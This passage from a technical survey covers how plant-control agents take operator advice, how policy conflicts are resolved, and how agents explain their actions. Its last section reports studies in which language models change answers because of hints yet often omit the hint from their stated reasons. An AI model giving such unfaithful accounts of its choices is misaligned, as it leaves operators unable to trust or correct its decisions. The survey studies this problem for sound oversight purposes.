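In a direct conflict, rules make incompatible recommendations for the same goal. One rule may forbid a plan that another recommends. Two rules may also recommend different values for the same variable, or different plans when the agent can carry out only one. Filtering works badly here because each rule removes the plan the other recommends, leaving none.

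In an indirect conflict, the recommended plans are compatible when the agent chooses them but interfere with each other later. For example, two rules may each lead the agent to start a large motor, but the electrical supply can't power both. Myers and Morley leave such conflicts unsolved because they are hard to detect in advance. This omission is serious for a refinery, where most equipment is connected to other equipment.

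In a "situated" conflict, a rule recommends a plan that current circumstances rule out. Suppose every vehicle in TIGER is busy, a medical emergency arises, and the supervisor has told the agents to adopt tasks of that kind. The plans for adopting the task need a free vehicle, so they aren't applicable. The only applicable plan is to ignore the emergency, and the filter removes it because it breaks the rule. The agent is left with no plan at all, although the supervisor clearly wanted a response. (The paper's own list of plans includes one that queues a task while the vehicle is busy, so the example only works if that plan is missing.)

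#### Ranking the plans

To deal with direct conflicts, Myers and Morley replace the filter with a ranking. Each rule $q$ gets a weight, and the agent scores each plan $p$ by adding the weights of the rules it satisfies and subtracting the weights of those it violates:

$$\text{GRanking}(p) = \sum_{q \in Q^{+}_{p}} \text{GPriority}(q) \;-\; \sum_{q \in Q^{-}_{p}} \text{GPriority}(q)$$

Suppose the shift supervisor has told the agent to keep the feed at its normal rate (weight 5), and the operator has told it not to start the standby pump (weight 3). Starting the pump scores $5 - 3 = 2$ and reducing the feed scores $3 - 5 = -2$, so the agent starts the pump. With a third rule, to avoid starting large motors at night (also weight 3), starting the pump scores $5 - 6 = -1$ and reducing the feed scores $6 - 5 = 1$, so the agent reduces the feed instead.

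The ranking always produces an answer if at least one plan is applicable, but enough other preferences can outweigh any prohibition expressed in it. An operator who says "don't start that pump" because someone is working on it is forbidding the action, not scoring production at 5 and the pump at 3. Such advice belongs in a permission requirement or in the agent's beliefs about the pump, where no sum of other preferences can outweigh it.

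#### Making room for the recommended plan

In a situated conflict, the plan the supervisor wants isn't among the candidates, so ranking them doesn't help. Myers and Morley therefore let the agent build new candidates. If only an unmet condition rules out a recommended plan, the agent looks for a "resolution plan" that would meet the condition and joins the two plans into a "proactive plan".

TIGER has two resolution plans for freeing a vehicle, one that delays its current task and one that terminates it. Both clean up first. For instance, a truck that has already collected supplies for a town might need to drop them at a local depot so that another truck can deliver them. The same method would help if a refinery's standby pump were busy moving product between tanks. The agent could stop the transfer, close the right valves and then use the pump to restore the flow.

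Interrupting one job for another isn't always worth it, so TIGER adds a proactive plan to the list only if it passes three tests:

- the current task is not nearly finished;
- the new task's priority is at least as high as the current one's;
- at least one of the supervisor's rules applies and recommends the plan.

Myers and Morley discuss other ways to decide whether to interrupt a task. A single formula could weigh the disruption against the tasks' priorities, but it would have to compare quantities that have no common scale. The supervisor could decide every case, but would then face many more questions. Myers and Morley intended to move towards a middle course, in which the supervisor's policies settle the clear cases and the agent refers the rest to a person. A policy might, for example, allow an interruption only for a higher-priority task and only if recovery is easy.

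TIGER's resolution plans were written by hand, which was practical because each task had fewer than five subtasks and the tasks didn't affect each other. A cracking unit meets neither condition. The clean-up after interrupting a pump transfer could depend on the state of several tanks and on whatever else is using the same pipes, and someone would have to write and check a plan for each important combination.

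### Policies in KAoS

KAoS, a set of policy services from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, resolves conflicts between policies when someone changes them, before an agent has to act. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a system designed partly to contain buggy or malicious agents, so it can't rely on an agent's willingness to take advice. A KAoS policy can permit, forbid or require a type of action, or waive a requirement to perform it. It can apply to a single agent, a class of agents, or every agent in a group or place.

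An automatic theorem prover checks each pair of policies for three kinds of conflict: the same action is both permitted and forbidden, both required and not required, or both required and forbidden. It can find conflicts between policies at different levels of detail, such as one about all rotating equipment and one about a single pump, as long as the software's model of the plant classifies the pump as rotating equipment.

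When two policies conflict, KAoS keeps the one with higher precedence and trims the other by as little as possible. If the weaker policy covers the agents $A_1$ and the actions $B_1$, and the stronger one covers $A_2$ and $B_2$, what remains of the weaker policy is

$$\big[(A_1 \setminus A_2) \times B_1\big] \;\cup\; \big[(A_1 \cap A_2) \times (B_1 \setminus B_2)\big]$$

The left-hand part keeps the weaker policy for agents that the stronger policy doesn't cover. The right-hand part keeps it for agents that both policies cover, but only for actions that the stronger policy doesn't cover. So if a weaker policy lets every refinery agent start any pump, and a stronger one forbids the cracking unit's agent from starting the standby pump, that agent may still start all the other pumps, and the other agents may still start any pump. KAoS also keeps a link to the original policy so that it can be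 restored later. Trimming is more precise than TRAC's ranking, which picks a winner each time the conflict comes up.

A policy's precedence depends on its numerical priority and on how recently someone updated it. Uszok and colleagues say this matches the intuition that newer policies should override older ones of equal or lower priority. In a plant, this rule can cause serious problems. Suppose that at noon a maintenance planner forbids the agent to start the standby pump, and at three o'clock a production manager, who may never have heard of the ban, gives the agent general permission to start any pump. If the two policies have equal priority, the newer permission wins, and the ban disappears entirely because the permission covers everything in it.

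The software notifies the administrator of the results of trimming, and the administrator can settle conflicts by hand. Uszok and colleagues also planned to offer other orders of precedence, such as giving prohibitions precedence by default or considering how narrow a policy is. Either option could preserve the noon ban. Giving prohibitions precedence seems the better default for equipment that people may be working on, because a needless ban reduces production somewhat, while a needless permission could injure someone.

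KAoS and TRAC suit different kinds of advice. KAoS catches conflicts early, which is useful for standing policies because an engineer can consider the conflicts calmly. But its policies cover what an agent may or must do, while much of an operator's advice concerns which of several permitted methods is better right now. KAoS also can't detect situated conflicts in advance, because they depend on what the equipment is doing at the time.

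### Advice that is wrong or out of date

All of these schemes concern advice that the agent can't follow completely. Advice can also be clear and consistent but mistaken. Krebsbach and Musliner's 2003 paper, which draws on visits to more than five refineries, gives an example of a control system complying with such advice. An operator means to open a valve to 9 percent but types "99" and presses enter. Even if the operator corrects the mistake at once, hundreds of pounds of extra material have already passed the valve. The disturbance can last for hours and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

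Nobody defends that behavior, but there is less agreement about what should replace it.

*Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) describes soft enforcement, in which a planner prefers choices that fit the user's advice but disregards advice that introduces conflicts. This keeps the planner working, and is reasonable when someone will read the plan before acting on it. In a control room it has a serious drawback if the agent drops advice without telling the operator, who will go on assuming that the agent is following it.

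As future work, Myers and Morley suggest that an agent could open a dialogue when following the user's guidance would interfere with its current goals, "rather than blindly following the user's recommendations". Krebsbach and Musliner go further, arguing that the automation should be "a teammate, not a subordinate", with a detailed model of the plant that it can use to question what it is told. Nayebi's proposal for shutdown ranks deference to people above the agent's task, which suggests that the agent should comply once the operator has heard its objection.

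A warning is a good first response when there is time for one. If the agent asks "Open this valve from 5 to 99 percent in one step?", the operator can answer with a keystroke, and the question could prevent hours of disturbance. The agent could also point out mistakes that colleagues won't mention. Krebsbach and Musliner repeatedly saw operators depart from written procedures, for example by closing a valve in two large steps when the procedure called for half an hour of small ones. The trainer who recorded these mistakes said he wouldn't raise them with the operators, for fear of offending them.

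An operator who departs from a procedure isn't always wrong. The experienced operators who leave some residual feed in during an air failure have a good reason that the written procedure omits. An agent that objects to every departure will annoy the most knowledgeable operators, and they will learn to dismiss its warnings. It should warn about a predicted consequence ("this will overfill the drum in four minutes"), not merely about a departure from the procedure.

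Refusing advice is harder to justify, because the agent would be relying on its own confidence, and the off-switch game shows that this works badly when the confidence is misplaced. The agent's response also depends on what the operator asks for. If the operator tells it not to start a pump, the agent can usually comply at once and object afterwards. If the operator tells it to do something that its model predicts would be dangerous, the agent can decline to send the command, explain why, and leave the operator able to act by hand. The safety instrumented system still applies to both the agent and the operator.

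Operator advice can become outdated. "Avoid the standby pump" makes sense while mechanics are working on it, but the rule may still be there a month after they finish, when nobody remembers why the agent never uses the pump. TRAC's contexts partly solve this by letting an operator attach a condition such as "while the maintenance permit is open". KAoS records when someone last updated a policy, but Uszok and colleagues don't list an expiry time among a policy's properties. A plant would be safer if every piece of advice had an author, a reason and an end date, and the incoming shift saw the list at handover.

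A ban with an expiry date could lapse while a mechanic is still at work. Preferences can expire automatically, but a ban that protects people should stay in force until someone confirms that the work is finished.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Operators don't naturally talk in features, roles and contexts. Myers and Morley give several of their rules both in English and in structured form, but they don't describe a program that translates between them. A language model can now attempt that translation. The difficulty is that ordinary instructions often leave out the part that matters. "Go easy on the standby pump tonight" could become any of these rules:

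- a strategy preference to try other methods before starting the pump;
- a permission requirement to ask before starting it;
- a limit on a variable, so that the agent may start the pump but must run it at reduced flow.

"Tonight" is just as vague, because it could mean until the end of the shift or until daylight. The translator should show its interpretation to the operator before the rule takes effect, such as "Until 06:00, I'll ask you before starting the standby pump." It could also list what the rule would have changed over the past week, which may reveal a misunderstanding that isn't apparent from the wording. If the labels can't express what the operator said, the program should report this instead of choosing the closest rule they can express.

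The alternative is to give the operator's sentence directly to a language-model agent and let it consider the advice in each decision. The agent can then make distinctions that no engineer labeled in advance. But there is no explicit rule that the operator can inspect, software can check against other rules, or the next shift can delete. The agent may also confuse an instruction from the console with a sentence in an old shift log, so the surrounding software still has to record who gave each instruction and when.

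With either approach, the plant's layers of control limit the damage from a misread instruction. In the simulated chemical plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built in 2026 for language-model agents, an agent can change the supervisory request but not the interlocks that act on it afterwards, so a misreading can't raise a trip threshold. It could still cut production for a whole night or wear out the wrong pump, because neither would trip an interlock.

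## Explanations drawn from the execution trace

An operator who sees the agent start a pump unexpectedly needs to know why before deciding whether to cancel the start, correct one of the agent's beliefs or write a new rule. The oldest way for a program to explain its actions is to display the rules it used, as MYCIN did. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. A doctor could type WHY when the program requested a fact to see the rule it was trying to apply, or HOW after a conclusion to see the rules that had led to it.

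A replay like this is accurate, but it can omit why the rule is right. William Clancey, who adapted MYCIN for teaching, gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains developing teeth, but the rule includes only the child's age. A doctor needs to know about the staining to judge whether a dangerous infection justifies an exception. The goal labels on PRS plans help only partly, because they show the operator what a step is for but not why it should work.

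### Plant models behind the rules

In a plant, the reason a rule is right usually lies in the physics or the equipment, so a program needs some model of the plant to give that reason. EXTRAS, a European project to build training and decision support for process control, organized its knowledge with this in mind. Khan, Kwaan and colleagues, in *Explanation, training and decision support for process control*, describe three levels of generality:

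- procedures, which list the actions that achieve a goal;
- associations, which link a condition to a result, such as an alarm to its remedy;
- equations or principles, which hold the theory.

EXTRAS also classified knowledge by scope (the whole plant, a subsystem or a component) and by precision. The explanation program first identified the kind of question the operator was asking, then looked for knowledge at the right level. Answering "What should I do now?" requires a procedure, while answering "Why does it react like this?" may require an equation.

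The project tested this on a training simulator for a combined-cycle power station. The station had at least 900 procedures, some with as many as 200 steps. The software compared each of a trainee's actions with the procedure and explained any deviation. But Khan and colleagues say the prototype contained no equations. A trainee could learn that a particular circuit-breaker alarm calls for checking the air pressure, but not what low air pressure does to the breaker. Much like MYCIN, the prototype therefore could not explain why a rule is right.

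A later program did include some of the physics. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to data from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor. The control-room light showed only that the valve's solenoid had lost power, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They didn't shut the backup block valve until 2 hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, and part of the core melted.

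The program uses answer set programming, in which an engineer writes facts and logical rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. One rule concerns steam in the reactor's coolant, which the operators didn't know about. If $P(t)$ is the coolant pressure and $T(t)$ its temperature, the rule is

$$\text{steam}(t) \quad \text{if} \quad P(t) < P_{\text{sat}}(T(t))$$

where $P_{\text{sat}}$ is the pressure below which water at that temperature boils. At 901 seconds, the pressure was 1213 psi and the saturation pressure was 1258 psi, so the program concludes that there was steam. It draws the explanation as a graph that links the conclusion to both numbers. An operator can check these against a steam table, so this rule, unlike the tetracycline rule, carries its own justification.

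The program's recommendation to close the block valve is time-stamped 16 seconds into the accident, whereas the operators took 8521 seconds to close it. The program also distinguishes between a command and its effect, recording an attempt at 11 seconds to close the relief valve without inferring that the valve closed.

This comparison favors the program because Hanna and colleagues derived its rules from the accident investigations and chose its 16 variables partly for their relevance to this accident. They also didn't test it with operators. The results show that a small set of rules can represent the accident and explain the program's conclusions, but not that the program would have recognized a fault nobody had studied.

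The published output also contains an apparent mistake. The operators opened two blocked feedwater valves at about 500 seconds, yet the program still lists both as closed at 847 seconds, and one of the sample explanations supports a recommendation to open one of them at 1201 seconds. The graph shows that the program inferred the valve was closed because a pump had tripped in the first second and the water level in the steam generator was low. An operator who had just opened the valve could see from the graph that the program was relying on the water level and had no reading of the valve's position.

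This explanation is faithful, meaning it reports the factors that actually produced the decision. The decision may still be wrong, but a faithful explanation gives the operator a good chance of finding the error.

### What the trace records

Explaining why an agent chose one plan over another requires a record of the choice as well as a model of the plant. This record is the execution trace, a time-stamped account of the agent's beliefs, available plans and actions. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, sets out rules for turning such a trace into explanations. The rules apply to agents written in AgentSpeak(L), a belief-desire-intention language in which each plan has a trigger, a context condition and a body.

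The trace stores three things for each moment:

- the agent's beliefs;
- its plans, with actual values in place of variables;
- the step it executed, which may be an action, a test, a change to its beliefs or a new subgoal.

The actual values and times matter because an agent may use the same plan several times in a shift. It may start pump B at 10:02 because pump A tripped, and again at 15:40 because an operator asked for more flow. An explanation based on the general plan, "start the standby pump", might not distinguish the two starts.

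A separate program keeps the trace and works out the explanations, so the agent's reasoning doesn't have to change. If someone asks about an action that the trace doesn't contain at that time, the program returns no reasons. A language model asked to write out its reasons doesn't automatically have this useful safeguard.

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, build on a method that stores only changes, such as a new belief or a completed action, because saving everything the agent knows at every step would slow it down. A program can reconstruct any earlier state from these changes. They also record which intention each event belongs to. A refinery agent needs this because it may be restoring a pump and handling a compressor fault at the same time, with steps from the two jobs alternating in the trace. To make the answers readable, they use a dictionary to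 replace the names in the agent's code with ordinary phrases.

### Goals, beliefs and preferences

An AgentSpeaX explanation is a set of factors, each with the time at which it contributed to the decision. There are three kinds:

$$D{:}(G, t) \qquad B{:}(C, t) \qquad V{:}(P_1 < P_2,\; t)$$

$D$ is a desire, meaning that the agent was pursuing goal $G$. $B$ is a belief that condition $C$ held. $V$, which Winikoff and colleagues call a "valuing", is a preference for plan $P_2$ over plan $P_1$.

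Suppose someone asks why the agent took action $x$ at time $t$, as part of a plan it had selected at an earlier time $t_s$. Five rules produce the factors:

| What the trace shows | Factor |
|---|---|
| The agent selected the plan in order to achieve goal $G$ | $D{:}(G, t_s)$ |
| The plan's context condition $C$ held | $B{:}(C, t_s)$ |
| Another plan for the same goal was unavailable because its context condition $C'$ didn't hold | $B{:}(\text{not } C', t_s)$ |
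| The agent believed the precondition of $x$ itself | $B{:}(\text{what remains of the precondition}, t)$ |
| Another plan $P_1$ was also applicable, but the agent preferred its chosen plan $P_2$ | $V{:}(P_1 < P_2,\; t_s)$ |

The first rule also covers plans within plans. If the agent started a pump as part of a subgoal, the explanation includes both the subgoal and the goal above it.

"What remains" in the fourth rule refers to a filter. If the agent has just opened the suction valve, there is little point in reporting that it believed the suction valve was open when it started the pump. So the explainer removes any part of the precondition that earlier steps have already guaranteed. If $\text{pre}(x)$ is the precondition and $S$ is the set of facts established by the earlier steps, what remains is a condition $C'$ for which

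$$S \wedge C' \models \text{pre}(x)$$

In other words, $C'$ and the facts in $S$ together ensure the precondition. If the pump needs an open suction valve and power to its motor, and the previous step opened the valve, the explanation includes only the power.

The first problem with using this filter in a plant is that $S$ comes from the effects that steps are supposed to have. At Three Mile Island, a valve stayed open after it was commanded to close. If a suction valve similarly sticks shut after a command to open, the filter removes the belief that the operator should question. A plant version should treat an effect as guaranteed only after a sensor has confirmed it.

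The second problem is in Winikoff and colleagues' published procedure for computing $C'$. Suppose a pump may start if its switch is on automatic or if a field operator has confirmed the start, and an earlier step put the switch on automatic. The procedure has nothing left to report about the switch, so it moves on to the other alternative and returns the confirmation. This result meets the formal condition above, but the explanation would cite a confirmation that nobody gave. A simple fix is to return nothing as soon as one alternative is completely guaranteed.

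### Why the standby pump and not the feed?

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate their rules with a cleaning robot. When someone asks why it picked up a piece of garbage, the published excerpt of the answer contains eight factors, five of them goals. A refinery procedure has many more levels, so an operator would often get a long answer to a simple question.

A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by giving only the factors that separate the two. The explainer derives the full set of factors, then removes any that would have supported the alternative equally well and any about plans the operator didn't ask about.

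In the pump-failure example, suppose the agent has three plans for dealing with the lost flow. It can start the standby pump, cut the feed, or borrow a pump that normally transfers product between tanks. The trace contains these steps:

1. The agent adopts the goal of responding to the failed pump.
2. It adopts the subgoal of dealing with the lost flow. The standby pump is available and the transfer pump is busy. Cutting the feed is also possible, but the agent prefers to start the standby pump.
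3. It opens the standby pump's suction valve.
4. It starts the standby pump.

The operator asks, "Why did you start the standby pump rather than cut the feed?" The table lists the full explanation for step 4 and shows which factors the filter keeps.

| Factor | Time | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: respond to the failed pump | 1 | No | Cutting the feed would serve it too |
| Goal: deal with the lost flow | 2 | No | Cutting the feed would serve it too |
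| Belief: the standby pump is available | 2 | Yes | Supports only the standby pump |
| Belief: the transfer pump is not free | 2 | No | Concerns a plan the operator didn't ask about |
| Preference: starting the pump over cutting the feed | 2 | Yes | Separates the two plans directly |
| Belief: the motor has power | 4 | Yes | Supports only the standby pump |

In plain language, the answer is "The standby pump was available and had power, and I prefer starting it to cutting the feed." If mechanics still have the coupling off that pump, the operator can see that the belief about its availability is wrong and correct it. If the beliefs are right but the operator would rather lose some production than rely on that pump, the operator should change the preference.

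If the agent had been unable to cut the feed, for instance because the feed controller was in manual, the explanation would include the belief that the controller was not in automatic instead of the preference. A new preference would have no effect in that case, because the agent would have had no choice to make.

The preference itself has no further explanation. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately leave its source open, so it could come from a careful comparison of costs or simply from the order in which an engineer wrote the plans. In Jason, a common implementation of AgentSpeak(L), the agent normally takes the first applicable plan on the list. If the standby pump is listed first, the agent never considers cutting the feed, and the explanation contains no preference unless the engineer has supplied extra information. An operator who isn't told why the alternative was rejected may reasonably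 suspect that there was no reason. Engineers could store a short justification with each preference, such as "a feed cut takes hours to recover from".

The software is still a prototype. Most of the recording is automatic, but for the robot example, Winikoff and colleagues translated the trace by hand into the explainer's input format.

### Which explanations people prefer

Winikoff and colleagues report that in two earlier evaluations, participants preferred explanations that used these concepts, especially ones that included valuings. That makes sense for the pump, since an operator learns more about the choice from "I prefer not to lose production" than from "the pump was available". Koeman and colleagues note that in the first evaluation, published in 2021, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand following the method. Its results therefore apply to the content of the explanations,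 not to the output of a working explainer.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), by Michael Winikoff, compares contrastive explanations with full ones computationally. The contrastive explanations were significantly shorter, and their median length did not grow as the full explanations got longer. This is probably the most useful result for a plant, where full explanations could be very long.

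In the accompanying user study, participants' preference for contrastive explanations depended on the scenario. There was stronger evidence that these explanations worked better, as participants who received them reported more trust in the system, better understanding and more confidence that the system was behaving correctly.

But the study also found that, in some scenarios, participants who received no explanation were more confident in the system than those who received the full one. The full explanation may have been hard to follow, or it may have given people more to doubt. If an agent is working from a bad sensor reading, an explanation should reduce people's confidence in it. Confidence and trust are therefore poor measures of an explanation unless researchers also check whether people trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

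Self-rated understanding is also a limited measure, and the study used only two simple scenarios. The study doesn't establish that a contrastive answer helps anyone run a plant. Experiments that measure control performance would have to test that.

Winikoff also warns that the alternative in the answer has to be the one the user expected. An operator who asks only "Why did you start that pump?" may have expected the agent to cut the feed, to wait, or to start a different pump. If the agent guesses wrong, its answer will be short and accurate but won't explain what the operator wanted to know. The simplest solution is to let the operator pick the alternative from a list of the agent's plans for the same goal.

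### Comparing two traces

Sometimes an operator objects to an action without knowing where their view of events differs from the agent's. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, treat explanation as a search for that difference. Each side starts with its own version of what should have happened, including beliefs, plans and the plans' order of priority. The two then question each other until they find something they don't share.

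Suppose the agent started the standby pump when the operator expected it to cut the feed. The dialogue could go like this:

1. The operator asks why the agent didn't cut the feed, and the agent asks why it should have.
2. The operator names a plan: cut the feed if the standby pump is in maintenance.
3. The agent asks why that plan applied.
4. The operator replies that the pump had been in maintenance since 06:00.
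5. The agent disagrees, because it has no such belief from 09:40 onwards.
6. The operator asks why, and the agent reports that the control system changed the pump's status to available at 09:40.

The search stops there because the status came from outside the agent, so the agent has no earlier reason to give. The dialogue doesn't determine who is right. The mechanics may have finished, or someone may have cleared the status too early, but the operator now knows to call the mechanics.

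Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because each new question either settles a point or moves back to an earlier time, and the trace has a beginning. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will reveal one of three causes: a plan that one side doesn't have, a difference over which plan takes priority, or an observation that only one side made. In a refinery, a missing plan may call for a change to the plan library and a difference over priority may call for a new preference, while an observation that only one side made means checking the equipment.

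In the worst case, the length of a dialogue grows with the product of the number of conditions in a plan ($g$), the number of time steps ($T$) and the number of plans ($k$). For five conditions, one hour at a step per second and 900 plans, about the number of procedures at the EXTRAS power station, this gives

$$g \times T \times k = 5 \times 3600 \times 900 = 16.2 \text{ million}$$

Real dialogues should be far shorter. The two published examples take 12 and 5 utterances, but Dennis and Oren chose them from a large number because they made intuitive sense. They say that many others contained digressions that looked redundant, and suggest reducing these by having each side ask "why?" only about points it disagrees with.

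The examples are dialogues between two software agents, one of which plays the human. The proofs assume that both participants remember their beliefs and apply the rules correctly, but a real operator may forget a condition or have no fixed view about which of two plans has priority. The operator also has only a rough idea of what happened and a few firm facts, rather than a complete trace to compare. The method may still be useful if the agent does most of the searching and asks the operator only for facts that its sensors can't supply.

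### What will you do next?

A trace covers the past, but an operator deciding whether to let the agent continue also needs to know what it will do next. An agent like AEGIS cannot easily show this, because PRS chooses its methods as it goes and there is no full plan to display. Musliner and Krebsbach consider this approach correct from an engineering point of view, because the agent chooses with the latest information. But it leaves the operator with little idea of how the response will proceed.

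Their solution, "pseudo-projection", makes AEGIS appear to look ahead without changing how the PRS interpreter works. The operator sees as far ahead, and in as much detail, as the reactive procedures allow.

In the pump response, for example, the agent can say that it will notify staff, start the standby pump and then adjust the valves, because those steps are in the procedure it has already chosen. If the choice of valves depends on the flow after the pump starts, the agent can only give a conditional answer, such as "If the flow is below 80 percent, I'll close the bypass; otherwise I'll leave it alone." A good display should distinguish conditional steps from settled ones, so that the operator doesn't approve a conditional step thinking the agent has committed to it.

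Even settled steps can change if a new alarm turns the agent's attention elsewhere, a step fails, or an operator refuses permission. In *Projection and Reaction for Decision Support in Refineries*, Krebsbach and Musliner list several sources of uncertainty that the software must handle: the plant's current state, the effects of actions, the accuracy of sensors, and whether operators consistently follow the approved procedures. Any of these can make a forecast wrong within minutes.

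True projection would simulate the agent's choices in advance. Musliner and Krebsbach were investigating a method for this, which they describe as more powerful but computationally demanding. It requires so much computation partly because there are many possible futures. If a response has five subgoals and three possible plans for each, there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations of plans, without counting the plant's possible reactions.

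Predicting the plant's reaction also requires a model, and Musliner and Krebsbach say that existing refinery models were not very useful for this. They lacked the necessary detail and, like the models in advanced process control, described normal operation. A training simulator is better suited to prediction because it already contains a model of the whole plant, and EXTRAS includes "tell me what will happen if I do this" among the questions an explanation system should handle. The accuracy of the answer would still depend on the accuracy of the model.

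For most operators, a forecast of the next few steps is probably enough, as long as the agent updates it and points out any changes. An operator who approved "start the standby pump, then adjust the valves" needs to know if the second step becomes "cut the feed".

### What a trace cannot supply

AgentSpeaX can explain an action in terms of its effects only if someone has recorded those effects. Suppose that starting the standby pump lowers the supply voltage and trips a compressor. The trace will show the pump starting and the compressor tripping a moment later, but it won't link the two events unless an engineer foresaw the connection. Winikoff and colleagues say that missing information makes their explanations less detailed but never incorrect, though an operator may still mistake an incomplete explanation for a complete one.

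Actions triggered by alarms are also difficult to explain. In the shuttle agent, an alarm changed a belief, and the new belief triggered a plan. Winikoff and colleagues largely leave plans triggered this way to future work, because explaining them requires linking the belief to whatever caused it. Programmers could avoid the problem by having each alarm create a goal, but the explanation would then start from the goal and might leave out the alarm. The framework also traces only simple inferences from one belief to another. If a separate program infers from twenty readings that a pump is failing, the explanation can include that conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

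Errors in the plan library are harder to notice, because the trace doesn't show whether a plan is correct. Suppose an engineer forgot to make the standby plan check for an open maintenance permit. The explanation will show that the pump was available and had power, but it won't include the permit, because the agent never checked for one. The operator has to notice that it's missing. Dennis and Oren's dialogue could reveal the omission if the operator describes the correct plan, which the agent would not find in its library. But this only works if the operator remembers that the permit should have been a condition.

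The volume of data would also be a problem in a large plant. The Three Mile Island program tracked 16 variables every second for 8521 seconds, or about 136,000 values. A cracking unit with a thousand readable points would produce about 8.5 million in the same time. Hanna and colleagues' program processed the 142 minutes of data in 30 minutes, so it could have kept up with the accident, but they didn't test it on anything close to a thousand variables.

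Storing only the changes saves the most space when little is happening. In an alarm flood, many values change at once, so the trace grows fastest when the operator has the least time to read it. Contrastive answers stay short, but the operator still has to choose which action to ask about, and the agent may have taken many in the past minute. The EXTRAS software could save an explanation to a log for review after the exercise instead of interrupting the trainee. A refinery agent could do the same with routine actions during a flood, and interrupt only when its next step depends on an assumption that the operator might know is false.

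## Language-model agents: stated reasons and checks on actions

A language-model agent can fluently explain why it started the standby pump, but the reason it gives may have played no part in the decision. A language model has no stored beliefs and plans like those an execution trace records. It produces both a command such as "start pump B" and the explanation for it piece by piece, through numerical operations on everything in its input.

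Suppose an agent's input contains an alarm for pump A, the plant's procedures, and an old shift log in which someone praised pump B. The agent starts pump B and writes that it did so because pump A had tripped and pump B was available. Both facts are true, but the agent may have chosen pump B because of the praise in the shift log, and the operator couldn't tell this from the explanation.

The surrounding software can still keep a reliable log of what the model received, what it wrote and which commands it sent. The log is useful because, according to *From Features to Actions* (2026), an explanation of an agent has to cover a sequence of actions and tool calls, not just one output. But it doesn't show why the agent chose a command. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and their stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible after-the-fact justifications.

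If the model writes its explanation after the command, the explanation can't have caused the command. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the text could affect what they do next. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) defines faithfulness for robots that reason in words before they move. If $o$ is what the robot observes, $z$ is its reasoning text and $a$ is its action, the text is "mechanistically" faithful when the observation affects the action only through the text:

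$$o \rightarrow z \rightarrow a$$

In an unfaithful robot, the observation $o$ may produce the action $a$ directly and the text $z$ separately. The text and the action can agree whether or not the robot is faithful, so reading the logs isn't enough to tell which kind of robot it is. Someone has to change the text and see whether the action changes.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes such a test, in which an agent had to accept the false premise that humans do not cause climate change. Its final answer was almost the same as before (similarity score 0.97). This result shows that the agent's written reasoning did not determine its answer, though it may have been right to ignore a false premise.

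### How often the stated reason omits the cause

A simpler test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this test to 12 reasoning models with openly available weights:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
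3. If the answer changes to that option, the hint has evidently influenced it.
4. Another language model then judges whether the reasoning text acknowledges relying on the hint.

In a test of language models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

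The kind of hint also made a large difference. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9 percent of the time, and a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5 percent of the time. The last two are the most relevant to a control room, where an agent may well see an operator's suggestion or a record of what it did on the last shift. If the agent follows either one, it may still cite process conditions as its reason.

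The figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's second method, which accepted certain key phrases, gave an acknowledgment rate of 82.6 percent overall and 97.3 percent for expert opinions. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young set out to extend, found rates of only 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A figure from one of these studies is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would explain itself faithfully in a plant.

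A more robust finding is that models mention hints far more often in their reasoning than in the answers shown to users. On average, a keyword count found mentions in about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful model overall, mentioned it in only 5.3 percent of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though the answers may omit the hint because they are short. In either case, an operator who sees only the final message may miss a factor that influenced it, so the console should also provide the reasoning text.

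Models that reason at length before answering seem to state their reasons more faithfully. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that when a cue changed their answer, these models mentioned it far more often than ordinary models did, and some ordinary models never mentioned it.

There is less agreement about whether larger models are more faithful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arithmetic experiment in which the written steps affected the answer in larger models but not in smaller ones. Young found no strong relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. These results are compatible because written steps can be essential to a calculation and still omit the hint that biased it.

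Unfaithful explanations can also be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether one model's explanation of an answer helps a second model predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested. An operator could similarly use an agent's explanation to predict what it will do if the flow falls further. But even if explanations usually improve predictions, one may still be wrong about the action the operator is about to approve.

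### A language model explains a grid controller

Another design uses a language model only to explain the actions of a separate controller. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this with a program that estimates German electricity demand and raises or lowers generation. At each step, a language model received the program's estimates and action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action to an operator.

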